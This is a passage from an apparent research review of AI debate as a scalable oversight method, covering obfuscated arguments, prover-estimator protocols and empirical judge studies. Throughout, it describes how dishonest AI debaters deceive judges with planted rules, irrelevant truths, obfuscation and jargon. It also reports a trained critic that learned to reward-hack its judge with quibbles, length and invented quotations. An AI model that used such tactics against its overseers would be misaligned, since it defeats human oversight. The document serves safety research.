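The problem is irrelevant by the minimal-subset definition. Once you know *y* = 1, *S* equals 1 whatever *x* is, so no minimal set of facts that settles the answer includes *x* = 1. But the problem is strong evidence until the judge hears about the fix. The rule about yumpuses is a milder example, since it could reasonably make a reader think Max was more likely to be fruity.

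A debater can stall several times, or raise one problem that needs several fixes. Suppose each debater has five turns, *f* depends on three features, and the dishonest debater can raise a problem that needs three fixes. The honest debater now needs six turns, so it can't finish.

This kind of stalling doesn't work in the Max problem. The honest debater doesn't have to respond to distractors before it has presented the four premises, and afterward no other premise can lower a careful judge's confidence. Stalling can work when rules have exceptions. The dishonest debater can cite a higher-priority rule, such as "dumpuses are fruity", in one line, and the honest debater may then need to find a rule of still higher priority that exempts Max.

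Two features of the model probably exaggerate the danger. The judge doesn't consider that a debater chose its evidence strategically, so it reacts to each problem as if it had come up by chance. The debaters also can't make general claims. In a real dispute about whether a bridge is safe, an honest engineer could answer twenty reports of cracks by stating that a repair crew fixed them all, and let the opponent pick one to dispute. Kovařík and Carey consider allowing such claims an especially promising extension. They also suggest checking for failing debates by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

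### Flaws that neither debater can find

In all these examples, the honest debater knows what is wrong with the other side's case, but Barnes and Christiano found that this isn't always so. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is large and neither knows which few of its steps are flawed. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

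That reply is weak because a dishonest debater could make it too. Honest arguments can also have many steps, and an opponent can always claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed without being able to show where.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody has been able to find. A primality test can prove that the factors exist. The dishonest debater denies this by choosing a number *X* and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. At least one claim is false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could factor the number by repeatedly dividing the range. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because a judge might accept that the proof of the primality test is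 much easier to check than a claim about factors.

They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, choose a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Together they entail *F*, so exactly one of them is false: the first if *A* is false, the second if *A* is true. Now defend "*A*" in the same way, with another uncertain statement *B*:

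- *B* implies *A*.
- If *B* implies *A*, then *A*.

If *A* is true, both of these claims are true. If *A* is false, exactly one is false, and *B* determines which. Defending "*A* implies *F*" in the same way gives four claims in total. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be it. Each repetition doubles the number of claims, so after ten levels there are 1,024, and someone who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

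Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments from the physics debates. Each had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded. On the individual statements at the ends of these arguments, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect. However, they gave worked examples without measuring a success rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were less sure that the tactic added much in ordinary free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already has easier ones, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

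Researchers still took the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show to rely on debate. It claims that debate gives the same results as a much longer process that humans can check, and calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for that claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that ways to avoid such arguments are being actively researched.

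The dishonest argument about Max is much weaker than an obfuscated argument because the honest debater can compare each claim with the list of premises and see that "dumpuses are yumpuses" isn't on it. This check would also work on an argument with 500 claims, although it would take longer. A competent opponent can therefore find the flaw, even though distractors may keep a judge from finding it.

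### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover then picks one subclaim and claims that its estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

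Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator states probabilities for combinations of answers as well as for single subclaims, so it can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but give zero probability to all ten being true. The prover has to pick a subclaim for which the estimate is wrong. Whichever it picks is probably true, so the 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the estimate is off by at most about 1 point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it is very small.

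The estimator also has to be consistent. If it gave a claim a 30% chance of being true and later gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 80%, a prover who called the 30% too low earns a reward for the difference. Rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so an honest prover who eventually exposes a bad estimate more than recovers its earlier losses.

The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can secure a certain minimum expected reward against any estimator. Second, for any prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Training a prover to earn more should therefore push it to answer correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the increase is exponential in the number of subclaims the prover uses at a time, so it is manageable if that number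 is small.

The guarantee for an honest prover assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't cause a large error about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong.

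For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, you would have to overturn one sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning any one of the 50 reverses the result, so ρ = 50.

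If an argument isn't stable, the prover may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protection against a dishonest prover doesn't need stability. They suggest that debaters could handle arguments that depend on every detail, such as mathematical proofs, with machine-checked proofs instead. Their results hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The work is theoretical. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error.

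This protocol helps least with deduction chains. The proof about Max needs all four premises, so ρ = 4, and a proof that needs 20 premises has ρ = 20. Splitting the chain into halves doesn't help. Each split has ρ = 2, but 16 premises take four levels of splitting, and the ρ values multiply to 2⁴ = 16, so the debaters do as much work as if they had checked every premise.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes a successor protocol whose guarantees hold for every individual question. The second debater can either win by showing that the first one's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. If the conclusion is wrong, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim. With a single level of five claims, as in the dishonest argument about Max, that chance is one in five,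 and ten separate debates would expose the lie about 89% of the time. The paper also proves that, for a given way of breaking down a question, no protocol that treats human judgments as a black box can do substantially better.

This protocol limits padding too. Suppose the dishonest debater adds 15 true but irrelevant claims to its five and argues that the conclusion holds if all 20 are true. A claim picked at random is now the false one only one time in 20. But ρ also rises from 5 to 20, so if the rules cap it at 10, the debater loses immediately. If the debaters instead agree on a rule that counts only the claims that matter, the irrelevant ones have no effect on the conclusion and the second debater never has to pick them. Neither debater has to prove that any particular claim is irrelevant.

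### Planted distractors as a model of obfuscation

Synthetic problems are also useful for studying debaters because their proofs are known and their difficulty is adjustable. Researchers can identify every irrelevant premise a debater cites and every step that doesn't follow. They can also compare debates with and without added distractors while keeping the question and answer the same, which they couldn't do with a debate about immigration policy. If dishonest debaters win more often when distractors are added, the distractors are probably the cause.

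The distractors are also the kind of premise a dishonest debater could use, since the argument about Max needed two of them. But a problem with planted distractors doesn't contain the invented bridge. A judge who answers it alone may get lost among the rules, which is a different mistake from accepting a debater's persuasive but false step.

A generator also can't tailor its distractors to the judge. Suppose a judge accepts a randomly chosen bridge 5% of the time, and a debater has 20 bridges to choose from. A debater who had to guess would win 5% of the time. If the judge's reactions to the bridges were independent and the debater knew them all in advance, it could win about 64% of the time, because the judge would reject all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Zhang and colleagues' results suggested that testing bridges on other models may not help the debater, but a debater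 trained against one judge might learn that judge's weaknesses.

The honest debater's job is also unusually easy, because both sides see every premise before the debate begins. In a dispute over medical evidence, one side can cite a study the other has never read, and replying may take hours of research instead of a glance at a list of premises.

Finally, the flaw can always be found. A judge could resist any number of planted distractors and still fail to find the one false claim among 1,024 plausible ones. Results with distractors therefore apply to debates in which the honest side can identify the error and has to get the judge to see it, and they are very weak evidence about obfuscated arguments.

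These limits make a judge's failures more informative than its successes. If randomly placed distractors mislead a judge even after an honest opponent has pointed out the bad step, distractors chosen by a dishonest debater will probably mislead it at least as much. If the random ones don't mislead the judge, it has only passed an easy version of the test.

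## Judges of debates over logic puzzles

Premise 2 of the argument is that a judge reading a debate has the same weakness as a model solving problems alone, and premise 4 is that the honest opponent's reply does not fully undo the harm. Logic puzzles are a good test of both because the right answer can be proved and the judge can see every premise. Researchers have run debates on such puzzles since 2024 but haven't yet compared the same debates with more and fewer irrelevant premises, so their results are only indirect evidence about premises 2 and 4.

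### PrOntoQA as a debate

Kenton and colleagues ran the largest early study, using models that are now several generations old. They turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and took 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides for three rounds, and four models served as judges. Five of the tasks, including PrOntoQA, were what they called closed, meaning that the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

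The right answer in the PrOntoQA task was the dataset's written proof. Kenton and colleagues made the wrong answer by negating statements in that proof, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. In the problem about Fae the cat, if the swap applies to every statement about her, the wrong answer begins with "Fae is not a cat". That contradicts the one fact given, so a judge could reject the answer without applying any rules.

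A dishonest debater in this task has to defend a proof in which someone else has already placed errors, in plain view. The debater who argued that Max is fruity had an easier job, because it could choose which rule to invent and hide it among true ones.

The task description doesn't mention irrelevant premises, but most PrOntoQA problems contain them, so the judges probably read some. Kenton and colleagues did not vary the number or kind of these premises, so the study can't measure how well judges resist them.

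They show accuracy on individual tasks only in bar charts, and their significance tests pool the five closed tasks. On those tasks together, debate beat consultancy. The comparison with direct answering is less flattering:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

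I would not put much weight on the GPT-3.5 result.

If debate made no difference to any of the four judges and the tests were independent, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one test gave a p-value of 0.037 or lower.

By default, the judges also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This was the condition in which distractor rules hurt DeepSeek V3's performance most. Letting the judges write out their reasoning did not consistently help and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

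### Why a judge who sees every premise may gain little

Suppose a judge answers a share *a* of questions correctly by itself. Debate corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *h* of its right answers. Its accuracy after debate is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is an improvement only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ah*. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, *c* has to be more than 1.5 times *h*. For one that is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than nine times *h*.

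When debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't read, *a* starts low and a good quotation can correct many errors. In a logic puzzle, debaters have no new facts to offer. They can only point out steps that the judge could have worked out from the premises, and a judge that missed a step may also fail to recognise it when a debater supplies it.

Kenton and colleagues found other signs that their judges relied less on the debaters in closed tasks. When debaters of different strengths faced each other, their skill affected the judge's accuracy less in closed tasks than in tasks with a hidden text. Debaters also generally won more easily when arguing for the right answer, especially on closed tasks, which is mild evidence against premise 3.

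Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect either. In a one-round debate, both sides write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other. This suggests that the judges either didn't need the replies or didn't use them.

Some of the transcripts support the second explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. They traced 11 of the failures to logical errors by the judge and one to poor arguing by the honest debater. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still chose the opponent.

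This supports premise 4, because an accurate reply was sometimes not enough. But the sample contains only debates that the judge got wrong, so it can't show how often accurate replies succeed. The analysis also doesn't identify irrelevant premises as the cause of the errors. The closest thing to distraction occurred twice in 12 misjudged debates about common misconceptions, when the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

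### Debates with conflicting rules

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* describes debates on BoardgameQA, whose rules have exceptions and priorities. One person did the project in four weeks for a course. The project used 120 scenarios, half with few rule conflicts and half with many. Debaters argued each scenario twice, with their positions swapped, which gave 240 judgments for most judges.

The results below are from debates between two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The published test statistics imply the counts in the last two columns.

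| Judge | Alone | After debate | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 67.5% | 80 of 130 | 28 of 110 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.2% | 79.0% | 19 of 29 | 7 of 52 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 65.8% | 64 of 96 | 50 of 144 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 61.3% | 34 of 74 | 53 of 166 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8% | 50.8% | 42 of 94 | 66 of 146 |

Haiku's accuracy rose by almost 22 points, while that of Sonnet, the most accurate model when answering alone, fell by 8. Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors and overturned only 32% of its right answers, but it had so many more right answers than errors that its accuracy still fell. This drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). When Sonnet judged debates between two copies of Haiku, its accuracy fell further, to 55.8%, and that drop was significant. However, these tests count each scenario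 twice, so they overstate how certain the results are.

A bigger problem is that the two columns of accuracies come from different tasks. A model working alone chose between "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", while a model acting as judge chose between two debaters, one of whom was right. Removing a wrong option should raise accuracy even if the debate doesn't help. If half of Haiku's errors when working alone were the answer that neither debater defended, and it guessed between the other two answers in those cases, its accuracy would rise to about 59%. Under the same assumptions, Sonnet's would rise to about 77%.

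Against those figures, Haiku's gain shrinks to about 8 points and Sonnet's loss doubles to about 16. Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better than chance. The assumed split of errors is only a guess, but a fair baseline would have given the model working alone the same two answers to choose from, as Kenton's study did.

The same issue explains what the write-up calls a catastrophic failure, in which every judge scored 0% when neither debater defended the right answer. A judge that can only pick one of the two debaters will always score 0% when both are wrong.

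The write-up concludes that moderately capable models may make better judges than highly capable ones. Its results don't support this very well. The worst judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was in the moderate group, and the best, DeepSeek V3, was in the high group, although DeepSeek V3 made only 81 judgments.

### A liger, a goat and an irrelevant pelican

One printed example comes close to the tactic in premise 3. The question is whether a liger suspects a goat. A beetle has captured a badger's king and torn down a fish's castle. Under one rule, any animal that does both wants to see the bear. Under another, the liger suspects the goat whenever some animal wants to see the bear, so the answer is yes.

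A higher-priority rule would reverse this if a pelican swears to the liger and a songbird does not hug the liger. The pelican does swear, because it invented a time machine. But nothing in the problem establishes that the songbird doesn't hug the liger, so the rule never applies. Everything about the pelican is therefore irrelevant under the definition for rules with exceptions.

The dishonest debater used the rule about the pelican and its priority. Sonnet accepted the argument, reasoning that the rule had priority, contained the word "never" and seemed to have its conditions met. Haiku picked the right debater because it found the other rule more direct. Neither judge pointed out the missing songbird condition. According to Haiku's summary of the debate, the honest debater talked about the beetle and disputed a different rule, so the judges may never have seen the one objection that settles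 the matter.

Sonnet also doubted that the beetle wanted to see the bear, because neither debater had quoted the rule that establishes it. A judge with the complete problem could have looked up the rule. The write-up doesn't make clear whether the judges had the complete problem or only the debaters' quotations, which a program marked as accurate or inaccurate. If they had only the quotations, this was partly a debate with hidden information, and a strong solver like Sonnet lost premises it had used when answering alone.

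The author looked at 37 cases in which Sonnet judged wrongly and Haiku judged correctly, and described three kinds of error:

- In 18 cases, Sonnet dwelt on the structure of the rules, often giving weight to priorities that had no bearing on the case.
- In 14 cases, it chose "unknown" although the premises settled the question.
- In 11 cases, it rejected a valid argument because some step lacked a verified quotation.

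These add up to 43 for 37 cases, so the categories overlap. Nineteen of the cases came from the half of the sample with few rule conflicts, which suggests that misplaced attention to priorities isn't the whole explanation. According to the write-up, a systematic examination of the cases was beyond the project's scope. The write-up leaves distractors, which BoardgameQA can vary, to future work.

### When a critic helps a judge with the same information

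The best recent evidence on this question comes from Elasky and colleagues, who tested judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. A proposer gave an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by labeling every answer correct.

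They also checked how often a judge that reached the right verdict had verified the answer itself, rather than summarising what the debaters claimed:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Verified, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
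| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges and had no detectable effect on the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. It isn't enough that the debater solves more problems than the judge, since that was true of all five pairings. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

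The gpt-oss judge usually checked an answer itself when it heard only one side, but seldom did so once a critic joined in. This matters for premise 2 because a judge that summarises instead of checking has no obvious way to notice that a true statement doesn't support the conclusion. Whether irrelevant premises would mislead this judge is untested.

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, using the same transcripts. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored 80.5% with consultancy, up from 69.2%, while the score with debate stayed at about 84%. You'd expect this if the critic mostly catches errors that a better judge would catch unaided.

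But whether a judge gains from debate doesn't depend only on its initial accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 the same kind of debates about unfamiliar technologies, again without hidden information. Both judges began at about 85% accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

### What a reply adds

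Later speeches hardly mattered for the three pairings that benefited in the code and puzzle debates. The judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of problems whether it read the full debate or only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. But the critic wrote its opening after seeing the answer, so the opening was already a reply. An honest debater may need only one good objection, provided that the judge checks it.

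*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as judge. The critic earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was right.

With the ordinary judge, the critic learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Such a quibble resembles an irrelevant premise because it can be accurate without affecting the answer. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer messages and won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards long arguments.

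They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could answer the criticism, the judge focused more on the mathematics again. The solver was then nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and no chance to reply.

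The reply therefore undid much of the damage, but the weakened judge still became less reliable as training went on. The solver's replies also began to include bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so they may have worked partly by persuasion rather than by explaining the mathematics better.

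## True but irrelevant statements and padding in debates over facts

Unlike logic puzzles, disputes about facts rarely come with a list of premises that a judge can check every claim against. A judge who lacks the facts can check at most a few statements and has to decide how far to trust the rest, so a dishonest debater can use irrelevant truths to appear trustworthy. The facts in these disputes seldom entail an answer, so this section uses "irrelevant" in the evidential sense rather than the logical one.

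### Fact-checking debates about invented worlds

In 2026, a researcher working alone ran debates about three fictional continents, so that no judge could know the answers from training. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote page-length descriptions of the continents, covering their political systems, history and unresolved problems. The researcher then generated 106 questions that required combining several facts. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

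Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read the description and argued for opposite answers. Each made three statements per debate. There were three debates per question, 318 in total. The judge was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge saw the description, but they could send a limited number of queries to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had access to it. Each query asked whether the description supported a statement, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

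This table shows the dishonest win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picked the debater with the wrong answer:

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they could check facts. A collaborator's funding proposal on Manifund, *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, calls this counterintuitive. The 70B judge made no mistakes with 20 queries, but the researcher tried this on only 39 debates. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would get through 39 debates without a mistake almost half the time, so this result doesn't show that many queries are better than none.

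The researcher read debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main kinds of mistake.

In the first, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle indicated it was false. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a party called the Directorate had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. This pattern accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. The researcher thought it might be more a flaw in the experiment than a deep problem with debate.

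In the second, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind.

### Trusting a side because of an irrelevant truth

One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the Ossene Compact's economy relative to that of its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The right answer is "strengthened", since the Compact developed iron-smelting while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. In the printed debate, the dishonest debater pointed out that the Confederacy had kept control of the mountain passes.

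Suppose the description confirms this and the judge asks about it. The mistaken reasoning would then go like this:

1. The dishonest debater said that the Confederacy kept the passes.
2. The oracle confirms that it did.
3. So this debater told the truth about the passes.
4. So this debater is probably reliable, or has the stronger case.
5. So the blockade weakened the Compact.

The first three steps are fine. The fourth is wrong, because the dishonest debater has read the same description as its opponent and can easily repeat true things from it. The fact doesn't support the fifth step either, because the Confederacy held the passes both before and after the blockade, so holding them doesn't show that its position had improved.

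A confirmed statement is weak evidence of honesty when dishonest debaters also say mostly true things. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's checkable statements are true, compared with 90% of a dishonest debater's. A judge who starts out thinking a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest should raise the probability of "honest" from 50% to only 51% after one confirmed statement, and to 53% after two. If the judge wrongly assumes that half of a dishonest debater's checkable statements are false, the probability rises to 66% after one and 78% after two.

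Such a judge relies on a rule that often works in ordinary life, where a person who gets the details right is more likely to know what they are talking about. The rule fails when a debater picks which truths to mention in order to win.

A failed check should count for more. With the same figures, one refuted statement should lower the probability that a debater is honest from 50% to 33%, because a dishonest debater is twice as likely to have said something false. This helps explain why the oracle's mistakes hurt the honest side so much.

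The error differs from the ones distractors cause in models working alone. When Codex multiplied the price of Maria's soap by her neighbour's 10 months, it used an irrelevant fact in its calculation. A judge in the fictional worlds can recognise that a fact is irrelevant to the answer and still treat it as a reason to trust whoever stated it. So the experiment supports a version of premise 2, in which irrelevant truths mislead judges, but doesn't quite support the claim that judges have the *same* weakness as solvers.

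The experiment is small, and its evidence about irrelevance is weaker than the 80% figure makes it seem. With one query, the 70B judge's errors rose from 6 to 28 out of 318, far more than you'd expect by chance, but most of the new errors came from the oracle's mistakes. The 8B judge, which was more prone to the irrelevance error, went from 59 errors to 68 with one query, 83 with two and 73 with five. Only the rise to 83 is clearly larger than chance variation, and only if you treat the three debates on each question as independent. The researcher sorted the errors alone, and deciding whether a statement was irrelevant takes some judgment.

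It's also unclear how the 70B judge got 98% of the debates right without access to the facts. Some of the right answers may have sounded better. In the blockade example, the right answer includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong one has no numbers. The researcher didn't report a baseline in which the judge answers without a debate, so we can't tell how much the debates helped.

The results provide little evidence about premise 4, because the debates ended before the judge made its queries, so the honest debater could not respond that the oracle had confirmed something irrelevant. Both judges are also models from 2024. The larger one made the irrelevance error less often, so stronger judges may seldom make it.

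### Padding and jargon in detective debates

People can also be swayed by features of an argument that are irrelevant to whether it is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using AI debates about four short detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The culprit is Fiona, whose pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

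The human judges read only the debate, not the story. Each debater described the events, made its accusation, and then gave a rebuttal. The instructions allowed debaters to interpret the evidence but not to invent any.

Liu and colleagues wrote a neutral debate for each story, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to include one of four manipulations. They had the manipulative debater accuse the culprit in some versions and the innocent suspect in others, to separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right. This produced 68 debates. They recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each, and excluded 31, mostly for reading implausibly fast.

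Across all four manipulations, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect:

| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a second supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early point | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
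| Jargon | Puts ordinary facts in technical or legal terms | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven faulty forms of argument | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind of manipulation, so the intervals are wide, and the study can't show which kind works best or whether any particular one works at all.

The reported 8.6-point shift is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that side used the manipulation (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%). But people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in the neutral debates. Compared with those, manipulating the first speaker's case didn't help it, and the whole effect came from manipulating the second speaker's. Only 72 people judged neutral debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues assume in their statistical model that the manipulation is equally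 strong on both sides.

None of the manipulations specifically tested distractor premises. Liu and colleagues required the reason added in the "verbosity" manipulation to be relevant, so it didn't test irrelevant padding. In their example, muddy footprints connect a man called Daniel to a garden, and the longer version adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that Daniel was seen nearby. A judge who finds the longer version more convincing may be responding sensibly to the additional evidence. The closest thing to an irrelevant premise is one of the seven fallacies, in which a debater dismisses a claim because of where it came from. The debater may be right about the claim's origin without the claim being false. But the study didn't estimate the effect of each fallacy separately.

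Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by showing each manipulated one to six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model's verdict moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. But a dishonest debater could screen its arguments in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' results with meaningless text suggested that this kind of screening wouldn't help much. The detective debates hint that it might help with meaningful arguments aimed at people, but the evidence is weak because there was no group of unscreened debates for comparison.

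The people in the study identified the culprit correctly about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of that gap may come from the stories, because each story kept the same speaking order in every version. Style may influence people more when they have little idea who is right, and a judge who could work out the answer might resist the same manipulations.

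The study also leaves premise 4 mostly untested. When Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's speeches, they kept the other side's exactly as they were in the neutral debate, so the opponent never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. They conclude that presentation can influence verdicts even when the other side has an opportunity to respond, but their debaters could not respond to the manipulation itself.

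After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias. About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Those who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate as the others, with 52% of their verdicts correct compared with 51%.

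Across the 242 written explanations, people who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been better at ignoring weak points about motive and behaviour, or the physical clues may just have been easier to find in some stories. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who weren't, at 42% against 58%.

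### Debate and mistaken beliefs

The detective study didn't measure what its judges believed before the debate, so it can't show whether debate made them more or less accurate. Carro and colleagues did measure this, in debates about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

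In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the technology wasn't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater stressed that the American government had invested in supersonic research. A fact-checker would confirm the investment, but it doesn't show that the technology failed or that there was no ban. A judge who trusted the dishonest debater because the investment was real would make the same mistake as the 8B judge.

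Debate raised accuracy among the 92 people in the main condition from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the accuracy of 80 other people went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It helps to look at how many people changed their minds:

| Protocol | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 | 4 | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 | 18 | 57% → 73% |

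The two protocols corrected a similar share of people, but consultancy misled many more, probably because nobody contradicted the consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Consultancy also increased people's confidence more, even though it didn't make them more accurate.

This is evidence against a strong form of premise 4, since an honest opponent seems to prevent much of the harm that a lone dishonest adviser can do. It doesn't show that the opponent counteracts irrelevant statements in particular, because Carro and colleagues didn't vary or count those statements.

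The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy on average. The judges clearly didn't just guess, because only 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong answer, and guessing would have led about 19 to do so. But their final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so they may not have done much better than chance. Accuracy among people who started with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, a big improvement, but most of them were still wrong.

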